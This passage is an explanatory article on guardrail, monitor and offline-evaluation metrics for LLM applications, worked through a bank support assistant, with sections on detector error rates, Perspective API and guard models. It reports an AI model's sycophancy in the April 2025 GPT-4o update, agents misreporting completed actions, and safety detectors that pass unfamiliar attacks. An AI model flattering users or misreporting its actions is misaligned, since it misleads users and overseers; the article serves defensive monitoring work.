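# Guardrail and monitoring metrics for LLM applications: toxicity, bias, relevance, verbosity and repeated failures

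## The three uses of a metric: guardrail, monitor and offline evaluation

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that generates a reply to the text it receives. Companies use LLMs to build products such as support chats, search assistants and writing tools, which can fail in ways that older software could not. A support assistant can follow its instructions and still insult a customer, treat one group of customers worse than another, stray from the question or take six paragraphs to give a one-line answer. It can also handle thousands of requests well but fail every time on the same rare request.

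Operators use guardrail and monitoring metrics to catch these failures. Each metric gives a text a score or label for a property such as toxicity (roughly, how insulting, hateful or threatening the text is). Software can then act on the result, or people can count how often the property occurs.

An operator can use the same metric in three ways. A guardrail checks a request before the application processes it, or a reply before the application delivers it, and can block, rewrite or redirect it. A monitor checks logged live traffic, often only a sample, to inform the operator, and does not change individual replies. An offline evaluation tests the application on a fixed test set, usually before the operator releases a new version.

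### A bank's support assistant

Suppose a bank's support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. Its developers have written a system prompt, the standing instructions that set the assistant's role and scope. The assistant must help with accounts, cards and payments, give no investment advice, and stay courteous. A customer types the user message "Why did you take £30 from me yesterday?", and the application sends it to the model with the system prompt.

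The model has no information about this customer's account, so it first outputs a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a function, in this case one that looks up recent transactions. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes a reply explaining that the £30 was an overdraft fee and how to dispute it. The software logs every message, tool call and result in a record that engineers call a trace.

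An agent is an application whose model chooses tools and works from their results over several steps. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's trace from its outcome, the resulting state of affairs. A booking agent can say it booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation, and the bank's assistant could report a refund that was never made. Toxicity, relevance and length are properties of the words, so they can be measured from the trace alone, but confirming the refund requires checking the bank's ledger.

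Real conversations run to several turns. In the arithmetic that follows, each one counts once, as one request and one reply.

### One toxicity score, used three ways

Suppose the bank has a toxicity detector that gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. A detector is any rule, classifier or model that labels or scores a request or reply. The bank flags any reply that scores above a threshold, say 0.8.

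A customer complains for the third time about a blocked card, and the model drafts the reply "Perhaps read our letter before wasting everyone's time." Used as a guardrail, the detector scores the draft before the customer sees it. The score is 0.91, so the application discards the draft and either requests another or passes the conversation to a member of staff. This protection requires the bank to run the detector on all 100,000 replies, and each customer has to wait for the check to finish.

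As a monitor, the same detector runs overnight on 1,000 of the day's logged replies. This is too late to stop those replies from reaching customers, but it lets the bank track trends. For example, the bank might see that the share of flagged replies has doubled since Monday, when a new system prompt went live.

The offline evaluation should have happened before that Monday. The developers keep a fixed set of 500 customer messages, including many angry ones. They run the old and new prompts on all 500, score the replies and compare the scores. Langfuse's *Core Concepts*, the documentation for a tool that logs and tests LLM applications, describes a support team doing this with a prompt meant to sound less formal. In the first test the tone improves, but the replies grow longer and some lose important links. The team revises the prompt, tests it again, deploys it and then scores live traffic.

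Vendors divide their products along these lines, though the names vary. Comet's *Guardrails overview* uses the term "online evaluation" for a monitor, which runs on a sample after logging and adds no delay, whereas Comet's guardrails run on every request and add some delay. The vendors agree less about which metrics belong where. IBM's *Run-time Monitoring* documentation lists conciseness and helpfulness, both scored by a second language model, among its real-time guardrails. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a widely used set of answers for engineers, keeps guardrails for clear-cut failures such as leaked personal data, profanity or malformed output, and leaves subtler qualities to checks that run after delivery. A metric's use therefore depends largely on the detector behind it rather than on its name.

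### Rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges

The simplest detector is a rule, a few lines of code that search for a banned word, a card-number pattern or a reply over some length. Rules run quickly, and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that pattern matching took less than a millisecond per prompt in a test. A developer can also see why a rule fired. But the draft about the letter contains no banned word, so a word list would let it through, and the same list would flag a courteous reply that quotes the abuse a customer is reporting.

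A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to return a score. Developers collect thousands of texts, people label each as acceptable or not, and training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is never given the written policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from the examples, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

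Small classifiers are fast. Majhi and colleagues tested several that took between 3 and 67 milliseconds per prompt, and the ones they priced cost from $0.17 to $13.54 per million requests. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 27 to 57 milliseconds for a family of trained guard models. Larger models can be much slower. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran two small classifiers and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on the same machine. The small classifiers had median times under 20 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 4 took 718 to 917 milliseconds.

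An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output against written criteria. The bank's prompt might read: "Fail the reply if it mocks, insults or belittles the customer." A developer can change the policy by editing that sentence, but the judge takes time to run. The judges in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) needed roughly 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt. Designs that chain several model calls are even slower. They added about 8 to 23 seconds per task in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a test of safety checks for LLM-controlled robots, compared with 0.12 to 0.60 seconds for designs built on a single fine-tuned model.

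Judges also cost more money. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared small trained classifiers with prompted LLMs on film reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries. A million requests cost about $5 to $33 with the classifiers and $192 to $2,702 with the LLMs, at January 2026 prices. For the bank's roughly 3 million replies a month, the monthly cost would be at most about $100 with a classifier and about $580 to $8,100 with an LLM. The LLMs in this comparison produced only a label of one to five tokens (word fragments), so a judge that writes out its reasons would cost more.

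Speed depends on hardware as well as on the kind of detector. On long film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez's classifiers took a median of 235 to 622 milliseconds on two ordinary processor cores, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, called over the internet, took a median of 345 milliseconds. The more expensive detector is not always more accurate, either. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform OpenAI's own policy-reading judge.

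Many operators therefore combine detectors, starting with those that need the least computing power. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade with a pattern filter, then a small classifier, then a larger model that receives only the prompts the classifier scores close to the borderline. On familiar kinds of attack, fewer than 2% of prompts reached the larger model. The cascade is weak when an early stage makes a wrong decision with high confidence. When the attacks came from sources absent from the training data, the classifier passed 72% of them as harmless, with scores too far from the borderline to trigger the next stage. OpenAI also puts small classifiers in front of its reasoning judge, and sometimes lets the judge finish after the user has the reply. Even so, this kind of safety reasoning took as much as 16% of its computing power in some launches.

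### Four measures of a detector's errors

To find out how far to trust its toxicity detector, the bank has staff mark 1,000 replies as toxic or acceptable. Then it runs the detector on the same replies.

| | Toxic | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In this field "positive" means "failure", so a false positive is an acceptable reply with a flag on it.

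Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that the detector does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, here 90 of 135, or 67%. One flag in three is therefore a false alarm, even though the detector is right about 95% of acceptable replies.

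The base rate is the true share of live traffic that has the property. You can't read it from the table, because the bank included extra toxic replies in this sample of 1,000 to have enough to learn from. A tenth of the sample is toxic, a rate no bank would accept in live traffic. Sensitivity and specificity should carry over to live traffic as long as the replies are similar, but precision will not, because it falls steeply when failures are rare.

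Most of this doesn't show in overall accuracy, the figure people tend to quote first. The detector is right on 945 of the 1,000 replies, or 94.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

The number of flags can also differ from the number of failures. The bank's detector raised 135 flags for 100 toxic replies, and other detectors' counts are much further off. Jeon and colleagues ran several safety detectors over the same 42,899 replies. Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5% of them as harmful, while a judge built on a Claude model flagged 25.1%. The test's labels describe the prompts, not the individual replies, so they can't be used to determine which figure is more accurate. If two operators had each used a different one of these detectors on the same replies, their reported harm rates would have differed by a factor of about seven, unless both had first corrected for their detector's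 errors.

### Moving a detector from one use to another

A team with a working monitor will eventually want to use it for blocking. In *Production Guardrails for AI*, a chapter from the evaluation vendor Galileo, Bhavsar blames that change for many failures in live systems.

Time is the most obvious obstacle. Bhavsar gives guardrails 50 to 200 milliseconds, while hamel.dev says they typically get a few milliseconds. Both are rules of thumb, and the bank settles on a limit of 200 milliseconds. A judge that takes four seconds per reply is therefore too slow to be a guardrail, but it could check the overnight sample of 1,000 replies, one after another, in a little over an hour. A low average can hide slow checks. The light classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) averaged 53 milliseconds, but its slowest 1% of checks took 326 milliseconds or more, which at the bank would put 1,000 customers a day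 over the limit. Streaming, where the reply appears word by word as the model generates it, makes things harder because a check on the complete reply comes after the customer has read most of it. Bhavsar describes a common compromise, which is to run light checks on the words as they appear and a fuller check at the end that can replace the reply with a correction.

The harm from false alarms also differs among the three uses. With a false-positive rate of 5%, and nearly all replies acceptable, a guardrail would block about 5,000 good replies a day. In the monitor's sample, the same rate produces about 50 false flags, which one person can read in a morning. In an offline comparison, false alarms may do no harm if they fall equally on both versions. But if the new prompt makes the assistant blunter without making it rude, a detector that flags blunt replies as toxic will score the new version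 worse.

Errors also compound when an application uses several guardrails. Bhavsar imagines five in a row, each 90% accurate. If each one passes 90% of acceptable replies and they err independently, only 59% of acceptable replies pass all five. With the bank's 95%, it would be 77%.

Consistency also matters more in a guardrail than in a monitor. An LLM judge can return different verdicts on the same text, which hardly affects a monthly average, but a customer whose message is refused by a guardrail can send it again and get through. A crash is also more serious in a guardrail than in a monitor, where the bank loses only a night's figures. If the guardrail crashes, the bank has to choose immediately between sending replies unchecked and sending none. Bhavsar advises letting a candidate guardrail score live traffic for a while without blocking anything, because real requests differ from the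 test set.

The last difference is whether the detector has a reference answer to compare the reply with. A developer can store one beside each message in a fixed test set, such as "the overdraft fee is £30", but a new question from a customer doesn't come with one. LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, another vendor's documentation, sorts checks by whether they need a reference. Checks for toxicity, format and length don't, so they work on both test sets and live traffic, while a comparison with a known correct answer works only offline. The bank can therefore use its toxicity detector on live traffic, subject to the caveats above, but for live replies it has to drop its fee check or build a different one, such as a judge that compares the reply with the bank's published price list.

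The fixed test set has the opposite weakness, since it contains only cases that somebody thought to include. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same checks on the test set and on live traffic, and investigating when the results differ. If the bank's detector flags 5% of replies on the test set, about what its false alarms alone would produce, but 10% in live traffic, customers may be writing things that the test set lacks, or the live application may no longer match the version that the developers tested. Reading the flagged traces will usually show which. The developers can then add the messages that led to real failures to the test set, so that the next version is tested on them before release.

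## Choosing which properties to monitor and where to check them

The bank could measure dozens of properties besides toxicity, but each check requires money and staff time. Instruction adherence, the degree to which a reply follows the instructions in its prompt, is an obvious place to start because the system prompt already sets out what the bank wants. However, this check alone may not cover everything.

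### How vendors score instruction adherence

Galileo's *Instruction Adherence* documentation describes software that asks an LLM judge, GPT-4o, several times whether a reply follows its instructions. Each time, the judge writes out its reasoning and then answers yes or no. The score is the share of yes answers, so four yeses and one no give 0.8. The software also displays one explanation from the majority side.

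That 0.8 means that one judgment in five was a no, not that the reply followed 80% of its instructions. A reply that plainly breaks one instruction out of ten should score 0, because every call should return a no. A score in the middle is more likely to come from a borderline reply or a vague instruction.

The metric suits failures that a developer can anticipate and write a rule about. Splunk's *Response Quality Evaluators* documentation lists the common ones: the wrong format, too many words, the wrong tone, a prohibited topic, and a missing element. Splunk scores factual correctness separately, because a model can give the right answer in the wrong way. The bank's assistant can also follow every rule about tone and format while quoting the wrong fee.

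### Failures that the score misses

Suppose a thief posing as the bank's fraud team phones a customer and tells them to move £4,000 to a safe account. The customer describes the call to the assistant and asks how to raise their daily payment limit. The assistant explains how, politely and correctly, and so helps the thief. The judge checks only the instructions in the prompt, and none of them mentions scams. The reply should therefore get full marks, because payments are within the assistant's scope, it has given no investment advice and its tone is courteous.

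Unequal treatment can pass too, because it may not show in any single reply. The assistant might usually explain how to dispute a fee when a customer writes fluent English, but more often suggest visiting a branch when the message contains grammatical mistakes. Both answers follow the system prompt, so the difference appears only when someone compares how often each group gets each answer.

Sometimes the instruction is wrong. If the bank's prompt still contained last year's overdraft fee, the assistant would score well for quoting the wrong fee to customers. An instruction can also be wrong for only a few customers. Galileo warns that overly rigid instructions may make a model less helpful in edge cases, the rare kinds of input on which an application behaves differently than it usually does. If the prompt tells the assistant to send every dispute to an online form, it will do so even when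 a customer complains that the form doesn't work with a screen reader.

Averages can also hide a failure that is rare overall but affects every customer with a particular problem. Suppose 100 of the day's 100,000 conversations concern a card on a joint account, and the assistant breaks an instruction in every one of them. If it made no other mistakes, its average adherence would still be 99.9%. The overnight sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one of these conversations on average, and none on more than a third of nights.

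### A procedure for the bank

The bank therefore starts from possible harms instead of from its prompt. Staff from support, complaints, compliance and engineering list what could go wrong, using old complaints as a guide. They rate each item for severity (how much harm one case does), frequency (how often it is likely to happen) and reversibility (whether the bank can put it right afterwards). An insult should be rare, but an apology won't make the customer forget it. A rambling reply may be common, but it wastes only half a minute. A wrong fee is easy to correct if the customer hasn't yet acted on it.

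Next they ask whether one exchange (a request and its reply) is enough to show the failure. If it is, and the harm is severe or hard to undo, the bank should use a guardrail if it has an accurate detector that finishes within the 200-millisecond limit. A monitor is enough for milder harms. If the failure shows only when replies are compared, even a perfect guardrail can't catch it, and the bank has to examine many replies together, either in its logs or in an offline evaluation.

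How the bank should look for a failure depends on how often it happens. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations will turn up about ten times in each overnight sample. A failure that happens once a day will turn up about once in 100 nights, so the bank needs to check all traffic for it or write test messages that provoke it.

| Property | Is one exchange enough to see it? | Detector | Use | Action |
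|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Usually | Trained classifier on every reply | Guardrail | Block the draft and have the model rewrite it; if that fails, hand the customer to a person |
| Bias | Rarely | LLM judge on pairs of test messages that differ only in a clue to the customer's group | Offline evaluation | Log any gap and hand it to a person, who can delay the release |
| Scope | Yes | Trained classifier on every request | Guardrail | Block requests for investment advice, with a note on what the assistant can do |
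| Relevance | Yes | LLM judge on the overnight sample | Monitor | Log |
| Verbosity | Yes | Word count, then an LLM judge on the longest replies | Monitor | Log |
| Repeated failures | No | The detectors above, plus software that groups similar flagged traces | Monitor | Hand each large group to a person |

Some of these choices are debatable. The bank could treat verbosity as a guardrail and have the model shorten long drafts before delivery, but a second model call would make the customer wait, and shortening can remove something important, such as the steps for disputing a fee. The invented pairs in the bias row, like any fixed test set, can miss what nobody thought to include, so the bank should also compare groups in its live logs where it has the data.

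*Agent Evaluation Metrics*, from the hosting company DigitalOcean, describes separate yes-or-no checks for toxicity, sexism and leaks of personal information, alongside a score for instruction following. The bank needs a guardrail for privacy leaks because they are severe, irreversible and visible in a single reply. A rule can block any draft that contains an account number belonging to someone other than the signed-in customer.

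DigitalOcean's "context adherence" score runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a reply adds information that its source documents don't support. The bank extends its price-list judge to its other published policies and runs it in the overnight monitor. DigitalOcean also scores whether an agent chose the right tool and whether the tool call worked. A wrong choice or a failed call may not show in the reply, so the bank looks for both in the traces. For a tool that moves money, a log entry the next day is too late, so the bank's ordinary software should ask for confirmation before the tool runs.

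### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

An organisation can know about a harm and still fail to check for it, as OpenAI did when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

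OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

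OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage it. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A list of possible harms like the bank's would have included sycophancy, but OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it.

The A/B test also had a weakness that more users would not have fixed. The update had introduced a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge its A/B tests. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, training pushed the model towards behaviour that then counted as success in the test. The bank would repeat the mistake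 if it tuned its assistant on satisfaction ratings and then approved new versions by satisfaction, because customers will often be pleased to hear that a correct fee was a mistake.

OpenAI's staff used live monitoring to find a problem that the tests had missed. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of early use and feedback, they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on proxy measures or testers' judgment, even when A/B results look good.

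The bank can likewise add agreeing with customers who are wrong to its list of harms. A judge can sometimes spot this in one exchange, but a mild tendency is easier to see as a rate over many exchanges. The developers can add messages from mistaken customers to their offline test set and refuse to release any version that agrees with these customers more often than the old one.

### The Air Canada ruling

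A reply can also be pleasant, relevant and false. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, applied for the reduced fare, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

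Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's small claims tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also said customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. It did not settle how far a company could protect itself by contract, because Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never submitted them as evidence.

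Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been an LLM, but a bank using an LLM faces the same problem. Checks for toxicity, scope, relevance and verbosity would probably all have passed the chatbot's answer. Comparing the answer with the policy page would have exposed the contradiction. But if the chatbot was repeating an outdated script, comparing the answer with that script would have missed the error, so the result depends on which document the detector uses as its reference.

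An overnight monitor would have been too late for Moffatt, who booked the first flight within hours, though it could have spared later customers. The bank therefore moves one kind of unsupported claim from its monitor to a guardrail. A rule finds any amount that a draft describes as a standard fee, compares it with the published price list and blocks the draft if the two differ. Deadlines and eligibility conditions, like the one in Moffatt's case, are harder to check with a rule. For those where an error would cost the most money, the application can insert staff-approved wording instead of text written by the model.

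### Monitoring by capability instead of by task

The bank's table covers one application, so an organisation with fifty applications would need fifty tables. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals instead organise monitoring around capabilities. These are general skills, such as summarising, translating or classifying text, that one model uses in many tasks.

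Their argument begins with older medical software. A program that predicts sepsis learns one task from one population of patients, and its accuracy falls as patients change, so it makes sense for a hospital to monitor each program for that decline. Developers don't train an LLM for a particular hospital's patients or tasks, so the hospital can't assume the same kind of decline. The LLM's performance depends more on its prompts, the age of its knowledge and the setting where people use it. Because many tasks rely on the same model, one weakness can cause errors in all of them.

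Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Staff see a few cases of missing information in each task, too few to reveal a pattern. When they pool the cases, they find that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. One change that shortens the input fixes all three tasks.

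Suppose the bank used the same model for two more jobs, summarising phone calls and drafting letters, and checked 1,000 outputs from each of the three jobs every night. Each sample usually contains about two outputs with missing information, but one night each contains five. For a single job, chance alone would produce five or more on about 5% of nights, so nobody would take much notice. Across the three jobs, the total is 15 instead of the usual six, and chance would produce a total that high on only about 0.1% of nights.

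Pooling can also hide a failure. If the letters alone had gone wrong, the total would be nine, and a total of nine or more would occur by chance on about 15% of nights. The bank should therefore keep the separate counts as well as the pooled one.

The paper lists nine dimensions to monitor, including toxicity, style and sycophancy. It measures equity by comparing the other metrics across groups, much as the bank must do to look for bias. However, it offers only a proposal and an invented example, with no trial in a working hospital. Its authors accept that their lists of capabilities and metrics are incomplete, that people need to check LLM judges, and that very high-risk uses will still need their own oversight. They also warn that one fix may not work for every task, and that a fault may be in the software around the model rather than in the model itself. At the bank, for example, a joint-account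 failure caused by a broken account lookup would be weak evidence of how well the model drafts letters.

### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. According to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

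The official text of *Article 72*, on the AI Act Service Desk, requires each provider to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's life to tell whether it still meets the Act's requirements. It must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the AI system's technical documentation. Article 72 doesn't prescribe metrics such as toxicity or relevance. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan.

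Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, and must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Most of the Act, including Article 72, has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers, including those in Article 26. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.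 The regulation did not postpone Article 72, but that article's duty to monitor high-risk systems has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes credit assessment. The bank's assistant doesn't decide who gets a loan, so even in the EU it would probably fall outside the high-risk category. If the bank built it to assess loan applicants in the EU, the bank would be both provider and deployer. The Act lets financial institutions build the Article 72 monitoring into systems they already run under financial-services law, if the protection is equivalent. As deployers, they meet the monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal governance.

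The 2026 regulation also makes some bias checks easier to justify for assistants outside the high-risk category. Comparing how an application treats different groups may require sensitive personal data, such as customers' ethnicity or health, which EU law tightly restricts. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The regulation extends that permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems when the processing is strictly necessary.

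## Measuring toxic output

The bank plans a guardrail against toxic replies, so its staff first have to decide what counts as toxic. Researchers and vendors use the word for rudeness, hate speech or any breach of a written content policy. A detector that reliably finds one of these can miss the others.

### Rudeness, hate speech and policy violations

Most researchers have used the definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A comment is toxic under this definition if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Hate speech is narrower, because it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, warn that researchers often measure hate speech with a toxicity score without mentioning the difference. A policy violation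 is anything the operator's written rules prohibit, whatever its tone.

The draft "Perhaps read our letter before wasting everyone's time" is rude, and a customer might well close the chat after reading it. It isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic. It breaks the bank's rule against mocking, insulting or belittling customers, but Meta's Llama Guard, which checks for 14 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to the abuse of code-running tools, would probably label it safe.

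Other replies are harmful but politely worded, so a detector that looks for rude language could pass them. "People from your country often struggle to save, so here are some tips" sounds friendly but demeans the customer for their nationality. "Pay the cash in smaller amounts and nobody will ask about it" helps a customer avoid money-laundering checks, though it is neither rude nor hateful.

Under the bank's own definition, a reply is toxic if it mocks, insults or belittles the customer, or demeans a group of people. Quoting abuse that the customer is reporting, or firmly refusing a request, doesn't by itself make a reply toxic. The bank checks separately for advice on breaking the law.

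### Perspective API

For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

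Researchers also used Perspective to score the output of language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which began with a test set called RealToxicityPrompts. Its makers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each in two. A researcher gives a model the first part to continue, then scores the continuation with Perspective. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, used 1,000 of these prompts. Its operators collected five continuations per prompt from each of 37 models and ranked the models mainly by the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic.

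Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate LLMs in 61 of them and to remove toxic text from LLM training data in another 29.

Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and users will get no direct help moving to another.

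### Problems with Perspective's scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions or always telling users. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell to 11,676, from 21,744 under the 2020 scores. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Both papers give the net fall as 49%, although these counts work out at 46%.

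The retraining also changed HELM's rankings. HELM's operators had scored each model's output when they added the model, so the rankings compared some models using different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models barely changed rank.

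The scores were also hard to interpret. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, far more than in most real collections of text. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that a comment from such a dataset was toxic. In a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 4%. Even treating the score as a probability is generous, because Hartmann and colleagues point out that it doesn't correspond to how common or severe the toxicity is, or to how many people would agree with the label. Researchers also had to choose a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7, and often didn't report it.

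Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, and its published documentation did not mention this limit. At the bank, it would have missed an insult in the fourth paragraph of a long reply. An operator could score each paragraph separately and keep the highest score, but each extra paragraph adds another chance of a false alarm. Perspective also scored each text without the surrounding conversation, so it could not distinguish a customer's own hostile sentence from one the customer was quoting.

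Perspective's errors affected some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later researchers found that Perspective too often flagged African-American English and slurs that LGBTQ people had reclaimed, and missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups. It rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues say nobody outside Jigsaw can trace the causes, because Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the training data or how.

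A detector with these faults can make a fair assistant treat customers unequally. If the detector flags the word "gay", the guardrail will block polite replies to a customer who asks about a joint account with his husband. The bank can test for this by changing only the identity terms, dialect or language in acceptable replies and comparing how often the detector flags each version. The next section describes the separate tests needed for unequal treatment by the assistant itself.

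Some developers also used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly flags text in a dialect, the training data will contain less of that dialect, and the final test can't reveal the loss. The bank would make a similar mistake if its guardrail blocked every draft that scored above 0.8 and its monitor scored the delivered replies with the same detector. The monitor would then report no toxic replies, however many the detector missed. The bank therefore also logs the scores of drafts and has staff label a sample of delivered replies.

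Perspective's record probably looks worse than those of its rivals partly because Jigsaw published more about it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Perspective outperformed academic hate-speech detectors on real-world data, although it did poorly in absolute terms. Its most obvious replacements share some of its faults. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name that users call. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, so that operators can keep running the same detector indefinitely.

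### How guard models work

Many of these downloadable detectors are guard models, language models trained to label requests and replies as safe or unsafe. They combine features of a trained classifier and an LLM judge. Most are much smaller than the assistants they check, so some are fast enough to use as guardrails.

The simplest safety classifiers use a fixed list of categories. According to the *Llama Guard* documentation, each call puts the user's message, and optionally the reply, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Google's text models work similarly, with four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment.

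Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context. One version judges complete replies. According to the *Qwen3Guard-Stream* documentation, the streaming version labels every token as it appears, so an application can stop an unsafe reply partway through.

Other guard models accept a policy at run time. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells operators to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user asks which dietary supplements reduce cholesterol. The model labels the request unsafe under its default policy but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice. The bank could supply its own definition of toxicity, with the exceptions for quoted abuse and firm refusals.

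Writing a good policy takes work, and some vendors now supply drafts. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. Hartmann and colleagues object that a custom policy lets whoever writes the prompt decide what toxicity means, and that people track changes to prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model. If the bank adds "sarcasm" to its policy, its toxicity rate may rise even though the replies are the same. The bank should therefore store the exact policy text with every score.

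Some guard models also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In the tests for *RealGuard*, three sizes of the GuardReasoner model wrote about 265 tokens of reasoning per item and took 425 to 792 milliseconds, well over the bank's 200-millisecond limit. Most models that answered directly took about 30 to 75 milliseconds.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. Researchers usually compare guard models by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1:

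F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

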